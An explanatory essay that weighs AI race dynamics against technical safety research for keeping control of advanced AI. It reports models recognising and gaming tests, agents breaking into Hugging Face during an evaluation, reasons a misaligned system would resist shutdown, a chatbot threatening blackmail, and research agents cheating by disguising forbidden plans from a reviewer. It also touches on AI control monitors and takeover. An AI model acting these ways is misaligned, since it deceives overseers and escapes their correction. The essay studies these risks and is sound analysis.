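# Competition or technical research: which matters more for controlling advanced AI

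## What competition and technical research have to do with control

Advanced AI may become hard for people to direct or stop, and researchers disagree about what will determine whether that happens. Some think competition between the companies and states building it matters most, because competition leaves less time for precautions and puts those who take them at a disadvantage. Others think the most important factor is technical research on how to make AI systems safe and how to tell safe systems from dangerous ones.

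One decision illustrates much of the dispute. Suppose a company has signs that its next model (the trained program behind a chatbot or an AI agent) may be unsafe, and a rival is three months behind. If the company holds the model back, the rival may release something equally dangerous and take the company's customers. If it goes ahead, it risks releasing an unsafe model. The company faces this choice partly because of the rival and partly because it has no reliable way to find and fix the fault quickly. If it could do that in a few weeks, it could release the repaired model before the rival caught up.

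### Why the company has only signs

Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows. The developers of a modern AI model instead choose a general design, a mass of data and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the output is good. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant. The gardener picks the species, the water and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. Amodei says the people who make these models cannot explain precisely why a model produces one word rather than another.

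The obvious substitute is to test the model and watch what it does. Tests catch a good deal, but they are weakest at detecting deception, which is the greatest worry. Amodei likens them to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may be informative, but nobody would rely on it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in commercial use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that leading systems can also often recognise a test and sometimes adapt their behaviour to it. A clean result may therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe. Mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" for short), which explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, is the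 main attempt to overcome this problem.

### Control, misalignment and races

People control an AI system when they can keep its behavior within what they intend and can correct or stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that most writers describe losing control without defining control. They usually mean that a system operates beyond anyone's control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that systems could not yet cause this, and that the evidence was not enough to determine when or how they might.

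In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get reward. The incident was a lapse of control over particular systems, far short of a permanent loss of control.

Misalignment means that a system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, hacking and ruin. Misalignment can arise because training rewards a proxy for what people want, and a capable system may find ways to earn the reward without doing what they want. It can also arise because many different goals produce the same good behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. Even without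 malice, a misaligned system could have reason to resist shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running and has resources.

People could also lose control while every AI system does as its user asks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how competitive pressure could lead people to hand over one decision after another to AI, until institutions are no longer accountable to them. Better alignment alone would not prevent this.

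A race is competition in which each party speeds up its AI development mainly to arrive before a rival. A company that works fast because customers pay for better models is competing but not racing, since it would keep much the same pace if its rival vanished. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also require a finishing line, so countries cannot race for GDP, which can always grow further. Their finishing line for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to let one actor dominate all others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, is the usual candidate for providing that advantage.

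Companies in one country can race each other, and so can states, but the remedies differ. A government can bind all its companies to the same rule, so that being careful doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. States can use treaties and inspectors, but no government above them can bind them all. The race between states also makes it harder to regulate companies at home, because opponents of regulation can point to foreign rivals. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration already makes this argument.

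### Carlsmith's model

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) offers a toy model that treats capability as a single quantity. (He also works at Anthropic, but writes for himself.) Each developer has a capability frontier, the most capable system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the capability level up to which it can build and use AI safely. "Safely" can mean any chosen standard, such as a chance of disaster below some figure. The aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

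Carlsmith names three factors that decide whether a developer manages it:

- Safety progress extends the range, or makes a given level cheaper to reach safely. It includes shaping what a system is motivated to do, limiting what it could do if it went wrong, and hardening the outside world against it.
- Risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the range are and forecasts where the next step would put them, by tests, forecasts and better science.
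- Capability restraint is the ability to slow, stop or steer AI development when it would be unsafe to go on. One company's caution counts, and so do limits on chips or money, promises that others can verify, laws, and boycotts.

He compares this to an expedition into a dark cave, parts of which are covered in a slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight that shows where the slime is, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the lamp has melted it.

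When there are several developers, each has its own frontier and range, and one can be careful while another is not. Each may also take more risk because it fears what the others will gain. But published safety research can extend every developer's range, and shared tests improve everyone's evaluation. Carlsmith also describes a catch-all behind the three factors, which he calls backdrop capacity. It is roughly how well a civilisation's institutions and public reasoning work in general.

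Competition affects the three factors from outside, mostly by weakening restraint, but also by drawing people and computing power away from safety work. Technical research supplies safety progress and much of risk evaluation. The model is crude, as Carlsmith says, because capability has many dimensions, risk comes in degrees, and a developer that could build something safely may still choose to build it unsafely.

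### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a company's frontier stands at 48 and rises by 3 points a month, while its safety range stands at 60 and rises by 1. The 12-point gap closes at 2 points a month, so the frontier leaves the range after 6 months, at level 66. In general, if the frontier starts at F and rises by f a month, and the range starts at S and rises by s, the frontier leaves the range after (S − F) / (f − s) months. If s is at least as large as f, the frontier never leaves the range.

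| Case | Frontier (points a month) | Safety range (points a month) | Month of crossing | Capability at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 1 | 6 | 66 |
| Faster research | 3 | 2 | 12 | 84 |
| Slower frontier | 2 | 1 | 12 | 72 |
| Slower frontier, research slowed in proportion | 2 | 2/3 | 9 | 66 |

Faster research and a slower frontier each delay the crossing by six months, but research leaves the company with a safe system at level 84, while restraint leaves it with one at level 72. Avoiding the crossing altogether requires matching the two speeds, either by speeding up research or by slowing the frontier. Evaluation also matters, because a company that believes its range starts at 70 when it really starts at 60 will expect the crossing in month 11 and spend five months outside the range without knowing it.

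Now bring in the rival, three months behind and moving at the same 3 points a month, and suppose that both want to build a system at level 100. At full speed the company gets there a little after month 17. In the starting case its safety range does not reach 100 until month 40, so a careful company would arrive almost 23 months late, and the rival would have been there for nearly 20 of them. Double the speed of research and the range reaches 100 in month 20. The delay is then under three months and the lead just covers it. Whether the rival decides the outcome depends on how fast the research goes. (The lead protects only against the company's own haste. The rival reaches 100 about ten days later, and it is safe there only if it has the same research and uses it.)

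### What "matters more" can mean

People who say that competition matters more than research, or the reverse, can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that it accounts for more of the danger. This is harder to establish than it sounds. In the starting case the frontier leaves the range because 3 is more than 1, and nothing in the arithmetic makes the 3 too high rather than the 1 too low. To blame the race, one has to know how fast the company would move without a rival. If the answer is 1 point a month, the race is responsible for the whole crossing. If it is 2.5, removing the rival only shifts the crossing from month 6 to month 8. The shares also depend on how hard the technical problem is, which nobody yet knows. Carlsmith separates the difficulty that nature sets from the competence with which people respond, and the overall chance of avoiding failure is a sum over the possible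 levels of difficulty h:

P(avoiding failure) = Σ P(h) × P(avoiding failure given h)

Developers who race recklessly may still keep control of advanced AI if the technical problem is easy, but if it is hard enough, even a civilisation with no race could fail unless it were willing to wait a very long time.

Or they may mean that an extra unit of effort does more good there. In the table, raising research by one point and lowering the frontier by one point each gain six months, so the better choice depends on how much effort each point takes. Competition could be the main cause of the danger and still be a poor use of one more person's time, if that person couldn't change it. A low chance of success doesn't settle the question either. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the expected value of marginal effort matters, not the overall probability of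 success. A one-in-ten chance of a twelve-month delay is worth 1.2 months on average, which is more than a research project certain to gain one month.

The remaining possibility is that one is useless without the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use Carlsmith's model to argue something close to this. Much safety research evaluates risk through tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts, and alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. The warnings this research produces are of little use to a developer that cannot stop. They add that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers get half as long to work with each generation of models.

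The argument is strong for evaluation but seems weaker for work that directly extends the safety range, since even a company in a race would adopt a safer training method if it cost almost nothing.

The value of extra time also depends on research, because time is of little use to a developer that learns nothing in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out a version of this point made by supporters of racing, that safety researchers need advanced models to study and, increasingly, to do some of the research for them. The table's last row shows the extreme case, in which research slows in strict proportion to the frontier. The crossing comes three months later but at the same level, 66, so slowing down adds time but no safety. The truth presumably lies between the last two rows, and much of the disagreement is about where. Carlsmith thinks restraint can bring real safety gains, at least in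 its first few years, and he also rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

There are four positions on these questions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that competition matters most, because racing raises the risks and removes the time and the restraints on development that safety research needs. The argument that technical research matters most starts from Amodei's premises that no one can stop the technology's progress and that many of its dangers come from not being able to see inside it. Amodei is also a source for a third view, that democracies should build a lead, partly through export controls on chips, and use some of it to get interpretability working before they build the most powerful systems. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, think the international race is overstated. They argue that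 China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), though it might start if Americans keep insisting that it is.

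## The case that competition matters most

The fullest versions of this case come from two papers that share two authors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of what supporters of racing believe: that AGI may come soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that a rival's victory would threaten national security, and that the rival is racing or soon will be. They leave morality aside and consider only the racing country's own interests, but still conclude that it should not race. Rendall and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the United States and China, drawing on international relations research on how wars start.

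Both papers assume that racing reduces safety. Building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a developer that cares most about being first has a reason to skip the extra safety work. One such developer may be enough to cause a disaster. When several actors can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one determines whether it happens, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, with several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

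### Dangers that remain when every model is aligned

Suppose technical research succeeded completely, so that every advanced system acted as its users or designers intended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes, by which they mean events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad. Alignment alone removes only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AGI. The other four are:

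- Whoever controls aligned AGI uses it to dominate everyone else.
- A state that expects to lose the race attacks the likely winner, because it cannot trust the winner to leave it alone.
- Rapid change disrupts one part of society after another, until the failures combine into a collapse.
- Competitive pressure leads people to hand over power to AI step by step.

Aligned systems might help people deal with these dangers, but would not eliminate them. The dangers also rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. Someone who stops worrying about takeover should perhaps worry more about misuse, since a system that reliably obeys is more useful to a tyrant. None of these dangers ends when the first AGI arrives. A country could avoid misuse for ten years and suffer it in the eleventh, after a change of government or the arrival of more powerful systems.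 This undermines the idea that whoever wins the race can safely enjoy the benefits.

The paper adds nuclear war to these dangers. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can strike back after an attack, and the paper describes three ways AI could weaken it. Autonomous weapons could knock out command posts or the nuclear weapons themselves very quickly. AI-assisted intelligence could find the submarines and missiles that are supposed to survive a first strike. And if armed forces use AI to make decisions faster, leaders have less time to recognise a false alarm or call the other side.

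Rendall and colleagues point out that states can count planes and missiles but have no good way to measure a rival's AI. Two countries could therefore go to war, each believing it would probably win. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. He may be right, but an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to launch in a crisis.

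A deliberate war to stop a rival's AI programme seems less likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The risk would be greater if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

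Racing makes these dangers worse because it hinders the remedies, most of which are social, such as laws, treaties, and institutions that can withstand shocks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI can help with these remedies, and cite evidence that language models can improve political discussion. But better machine learning will not by itself produce an agreement between the United States and China that removes the losing side's reason to strike first. Such agreements take time and some openness, and a race leaves less time and gives each side reasons for secrecy.

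These arguments make a strong case that alignment is not enough, but a weaker case that competition is the main problem, because some of the dangers could arise without a race. A developer with no rivals could also misuse AGI, perhaps more easily than one with rivals.

### Warnings that nobody can act on

A test that reveals a dangerous model does little good if the developer cannot stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum extend this point to methods beyond testing. One is AI control, which means running a model under monitoring and restrictions designed to hold even if the model is trying to cause harm. Most researchers who work on it expect it to succeed only up to some level of capability, so someone has to keep the most capable models below that level. Similarly, a monitor that catches a model acting maliciously is useful only if the developer then withdraws the model.

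As an invented example, suppose a test has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous model, and the developer has a 10% chance of heeding the warning. The test then has a 5% chance of preventing the release, the product of the two probabilities. Improving the test to catch 90% of dangerous models raises that chance only to 9%, while keeping the original test and getting the developer to heed half of all warnings raises it to 25%. But the formula is symmetrical. If the test were the weak part, catching one dangerous model in ten, improving it would do more good than making the developer more cautious.

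The argument favours work on competition only if the willingness to stop is scarcer than the ability to detect danger. In 2026 some people who lobby governments on AI safety argued that it is, and that a lack of political will is now the main obstacle. They said researchers already know of many precautions that companies do not take and governments do not require, so one more discovery would probably go unused too. Many of the officials who would have to act have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. These advocates also expect the imbalance to grow, because AI can speed up research but people will still need time to persuade one another.

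This account is plausible for the next few years but less convincing further ahead, because its supporters generally agree that nobody yet knows a robust way to align a superintelligence. Even if governments required every known precaution, those precautions might not be enough.

### Less research at every level of capability

Competition also reduces how much research people can do before each new level of capability arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that racing halves the time researchers have with each generation of models, and they point out that the loss adds up over the generations. When a given level of capability arrives, people know less about how to make it safe than they would have known on a slower path.

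Racing also draws people and computing power away from safety work. Rendall and colleagues add that racing states would find it much harder to cooperate on safety research. Nobody knows how much work the core technical problems require, so a country that races is betting that less work will be enough.

The best objection to this argument comes from supporters of racing, who say that safety research itself needs advanced models. Results from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones, and OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and use it to align more powerful systems.

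Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a slower pace gives researchers longer with every model, including the most capable ones. This seems right as far as it goes. Researchers can need a capable model without needing the next one to arrive quickly. If an AI system can do safety research, having it for twice as long before its successor appears yields about twice as much research. The solution may come later, but AI will be less capable when it does, which keeps the frontier within the safety range.

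The objection still holds if researchers soon run out of things to learn from a given model. Suppose they learn nearly everything useful in six months. Stretching the interval between generations from three months to six would then help a lot, but stretching it from six to twelve would add almost nothing. How long the learning takes is an empirical question and probably varies by kind of research. Work on training methods may need each new model, while passing a law or setting up an inspection system may take years whatever the models can do.

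The plan to let AI do the research also depends on a company setting aside enough computing power for it. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its plan, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company had not given the team the promised fifth of its computing power. Competition may not have been the reason, but it makes such a promise harder to keep.

### Why a country might race anyway

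A supporter of racing can accept much of this and still say that holding back is pointless if the rival goes ahead, because most of the danger would exist anyway and the country would also lose the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the problem as a game between two countries, each of which can race or hold back, and give four versions of the payoffs. The two countries' positions are symmetrical, so the table shows the payoffs for only one of them. Higher numbers are better.

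| Version | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for it in either case, but when both race they get 2 each, and they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

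The dangers of racing reduce the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. Each country's best choice is still to race, because racing gets it 4 rather than 3 if the other doesn't race, and 1 rather than 0 if the other does. A selfish country should therefore race, based on these numbers alone.

The authors still reject racing, because this reasoning treats the rival's choice as fixed. No country is certain to race, and one that sees its rival racing is more likely to start. It may decide that racing is its only protection, or wrongly conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. A country that holds back can still try to change its rival's mind through agreements or deterrence.

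Suppose the rival would race with a probability of 80% if the country races and 20% if it holds back. With the payoffs in the second row, racing is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 on average, and holding back is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Holding back is now better, although the payoffs are the same. In that row, this is true whenever racing raises the chance that the rival races by more than 33 percentage points. The threshold is just an illustration, since only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter, but it shows that the argument succeeds only if a country has considerable influence over its rival. The paper takes no position on what to do about a rival that will race whatever happens.

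They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. If progress is gradual, such an advantage may require a very large lead, and large leads are hard to keep. They judged in 2025 that AI companies could not prevent a determined state from stealing a model. Rivals can also copy a leading model's abilities by training on its answers, and a rival that is falling behind could sabotage the leader's data centres. Very fast self-improvement might produce a large enough lead, but people would also be most likely to lose control then, which would leave no country with the advantage.

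When the prize is smaller, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. The paper's claim that racing is no longer the dominant strategy is therefore true only in a narrow sense. A country that has any doubt that its rival will hold back, and can't influence that choice, would still race.

Only the bottom row changes the choice without any appeal to influence. There, successful cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. With these numbers, holding back is better if the chance that the rival races is below two thirds. But a payoff of 5 assumes that cooperation works, which requires a way for each side to verify the other's conduct without relying on its word, and penalties severe enough to deter cheating.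 The paper acknowledges that there are few concrete proposals for such penalties.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly in the racer's own interest, but racers may do it anyway. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which companies race when the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

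### Whether restraint only postpones the danger

If a country or company holds back and nobody learns how to build the technology safely, the same danger returns later. Supporters of restraint largely accept this. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be hard to control through international limits.

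Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the same weakness in a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang for mutually assured AI malfunction. Under it, states would deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. The threat works while a project needs an enormous data centre that a rival can find and attack. As chips and algorithms improve, projects will stop needing one. The arrangement could also lead to war, especially if cyberattacks failed and missiles were the only threat left.

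They answer that a delay is valuable if people use it. Deterrence might provide extra time, and cooperation could help people make more technical and social progress in each extra year. This is reasonable, but it means that restraint needs research to succeed.

Rendall and colleagues go further, arguing that safety research by one country could help everyone. No state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a state that solved the alignment problem would have good reason to share the solution. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues also think that joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail.

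### Safety as a lasting institutional task

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), Stephen Casper doubts that there will be a single winner. He expects advanced AI to spread, as earlier transformative technologies did. Some of its developers will then be malicious or reckless, and better alignment would make their systems more useful to them. He argues that alignment could be enough for safety only if no catastrophe came from AI's wider effects on society and the people in charge were reliably benevolent and responsible, and he considers both conditions highly uncertain.

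Casper's main comparison is with nuclear technology. Engineers have almost completely solved the technical problem, in the sense that reactors produce power and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to. The world is still in danger of nuclear war because of its institutions. Casper therefore wants people who work on AI safety to focus on building governments' capacity, making developers more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters. He doesn't expect this work to ever be finished.

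A technical alignment researcher objected in a reply to the essay that hardly anyone in the field believes a technical solution would be enough. Technical researchers talk about governance and competition all the time, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a centre of technical alignment work, has moved into governance. Casper answered that he was judging people by what they work on, and that many behave as if alignment were enough.

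The researcher also argued that technical work is still necessary, because humanity must either never build superintelligence or find adequate safety practices and make sure that developers follow them. The researcher compared these practices to BSL-4, the strictest precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Some laboratories use weaker precautions when they shouldn't, but it was still worth inventing the strict ones. Some people should make them cheaper and easier to use while others press laboratories to adopt them.

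Casper agreed that such precautions are good to have. He and the researcher mainly disagreed about how hard alignment is. Casper thinks it more likely than not that people are already good enough at it, whereas the researcher expects future systems to be much harder to align than present ones. If Casper is right, further alignment research has little to add and institutions matter far more. But the nuclear comparison cannot show that he is right, because engineers have already solved the technical problem in the nuclear case. The Hugging Face break-in also makes his claim look weaker, although one could argue that better containment would have prevented it.

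Another commenter questioned whether the institutional problem would last. The commenter argued that many coordination failures happen because people are not clever enough to find a good arrangement, and that systems much more capable than humans might find one within a few decades. Casper suspected that this view depends on a small group taking over the world and displacing existing institutions, which he thinks unlikely. The commenter denied that it depends on a takeover and said that more intelligent systems could improve institutions by honest means. If so, alignment would have to come first, because people could not safely let a system settle their disputes without good reason to trust it.

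## The case that technical research matters most

Even if the United States and China ended their rivalry and built a superintelligence together, slowly and without secrets, they would still lose control of it unless someone knew how to make such a system do what people intend. Competition affects who builds advanced AI and how soon, but developers need to know how to control it whether or not they are competing.

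The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds the strongest version of this view. MIRI (2025) repeats a warning from a book by its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. If they are right, the outcome will be the same whoever builds it first.

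Technical research could also produce safe methods that require almost no extra money or time and barely reduce performance. Rivals would then adopt them without a treaty, because an unsafe system would no longer offer any advantage. Research could therefore remove much of the danger of a race without ending it. Misuse, war and a gradual handover of power would remain possible, but research would deal with the danger that worries most people in this debate, a takeover by misaligned AI.

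### Amodei's argument from opacity

Amodei traces several dangers to the opacity of AI models. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour, so they cannot rule it out. Opacity also makes misuse hard to prevent. Companies put filters on their models, but users find jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. The only way to discover a jailbreak is to try it. If researchers could see what dangerous knowledge a model has and how jailbreaks release it, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

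Opacity also makes it hard to settle whether training could produce a model that deceives people and seeks power. In April 2025 Amodei thought that nobody had solid real-world evidence of this, because researchers could not catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. Some people found the theoretical arguments convincing and others found them laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". He doubted that even companies within democracies would slow down, but thought that truly compelling evidence might make it just possible. If so, better research could make restraint politically possible. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in can supply evidence too, but only after something has gone wrong.

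Training can make tests of behaviour even less reliable against a deceptive system. If developers train a model until it passes their tests, they can't easily tell whether it has become safe or has learned to look safe. Amodei wants interpretability to be an independent check, like a test set, which developers keep out of training so that a model can't score well by memorising the answers. A developer would scan the model's internals, train it to correct a fault and scan it again. He warns developers against training a model directly on the scan results, because the scan would then stop being independent. Even using scans too often to guide one training run gradually makes them less reliable.

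Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which may be out of reach, since the earliest date in Amodei's forecast for the full MRI is 2030.

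If the earliest dates in both forecasts are right, powerful AI will arrive at least three years before the scan that is supposed to make it safe. Amodei replies that partial progress counts, because every advance helps people find more faults. He also proposes ways to speed up the research or gain time for it, including more researchers, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. Competition therefore has a large role in his argument, because it helps determine whether the research finishes in time.

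### The price of a safe system

The safety tax is the extra time or money that a safe system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an unsafe one. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, the system loses all of its performance when the developer aligns it.

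The reference entry *Alignment tax* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between finding ways to pay the tax, for example by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, and reducing it by making AI easier to align. Research reduces the tax, whereas a race makes it harder for developers to pay.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the safety rules then under discussion. Bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focused on making the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could cause mass-casualty events. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already ran similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries,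 so he allowed $25 million for testing. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most about 0.1% to that cost. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the cost of the rules would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs.

He added another 1% for the demands he expected next, outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. By his estimate the United States had ten times China's computing power, and 2% in extra costs would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. He equated the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power takes the same amount of time, the reduction in that lead can be calculated as follows.

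| Extra cost of training | Remaining advantage in computing power | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

Alexander considers a case like the bottom row, where his 1% figure is ten times too low and ten such measures add up. He accepts that costs of that size might change the outcome of a close race. He also thinks safety rules could help the United States stay ahead, because some push companies to protect their models from theft.

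The estimate of what testing costs is convincing, though every input is rough. But it leaves out the time needed to fix the problems that tests find. If a test shows that a model is unsafe and the repair takes three months, the company loses three months. The estimate is also based on rules about as light as those of 2025, and Alexander accepts that much stronger ones could slow American AI substantially.

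Measures that change the model itself may also make it perform worse. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines this cost for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If J(θ₀) is the model's score on reasoning tasks before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards, then

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

If making a model safer lowers its score from 80 to 74, the "safety tax" is 6, and if the score stays at 80 or rises, there is no tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews research in which safety training weakened reasoning, and other work in which training on reasoning badly damaged safety. Researchers have tried to reduce the loss, for example by freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a different method, adding synthetic data to the material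 a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several kinds of evidence and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

These results are encouraging, but they concern present models, and the tax may change as models become more capable. *Safety tax functions* compares two kinds of problem. Some have a solution that takes little extra work once someone has found it, such as building with fire-resistant materials. Others, such as computer security, need continual work because each advance opens new ways to attack.

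Suppose that safety takes a one-time 10 units of work. The tax is 10% when developers have put 100 units into capability, and 1% when they have put in 1,000. If every 10 units of capability work instead require another unit of safety work, the tax stays at 10%. The post's author expects most technologies to fall between these cases, with a tax that rises to a peak and then settles at a lower level. For AI, the author guesses that the peak will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If that is right, Alexander's 1% comes from a part of the curve where the tax is low, and is a poor guide to the measures that will matter most.

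### AI systems that do the safety research

Both the tax and the timetable would improve if AI systems could do much of the safety research. Anthropic has published two experiments on this with versions of its model Claude. In the earlier one, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for better ways for a weaker model to train a stronger one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models.

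Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems. They chose ten alignment failures that existing benchmarks (standard tests) can measure, including deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results on a forum.

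The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left any benchmark unimproved. They rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also forbade the agents to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark questions.

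According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

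Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the average human idea. But Anthropic also reports that the best automated method did only 20% better than the best human one. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 paid to the study's human researchers.

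In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This suggests a model could help align its successor. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

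The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the study's reported methods came from cheating, though Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the evaluation. They also note that agents have no target when nobody has built a benchmark for a failure. Some failures may appear only during days of work, which makes experiments slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

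Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about problems that no benchmark can settle. Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful system would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so they have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, which people are often bad at. Even honest agents could therefore produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong.

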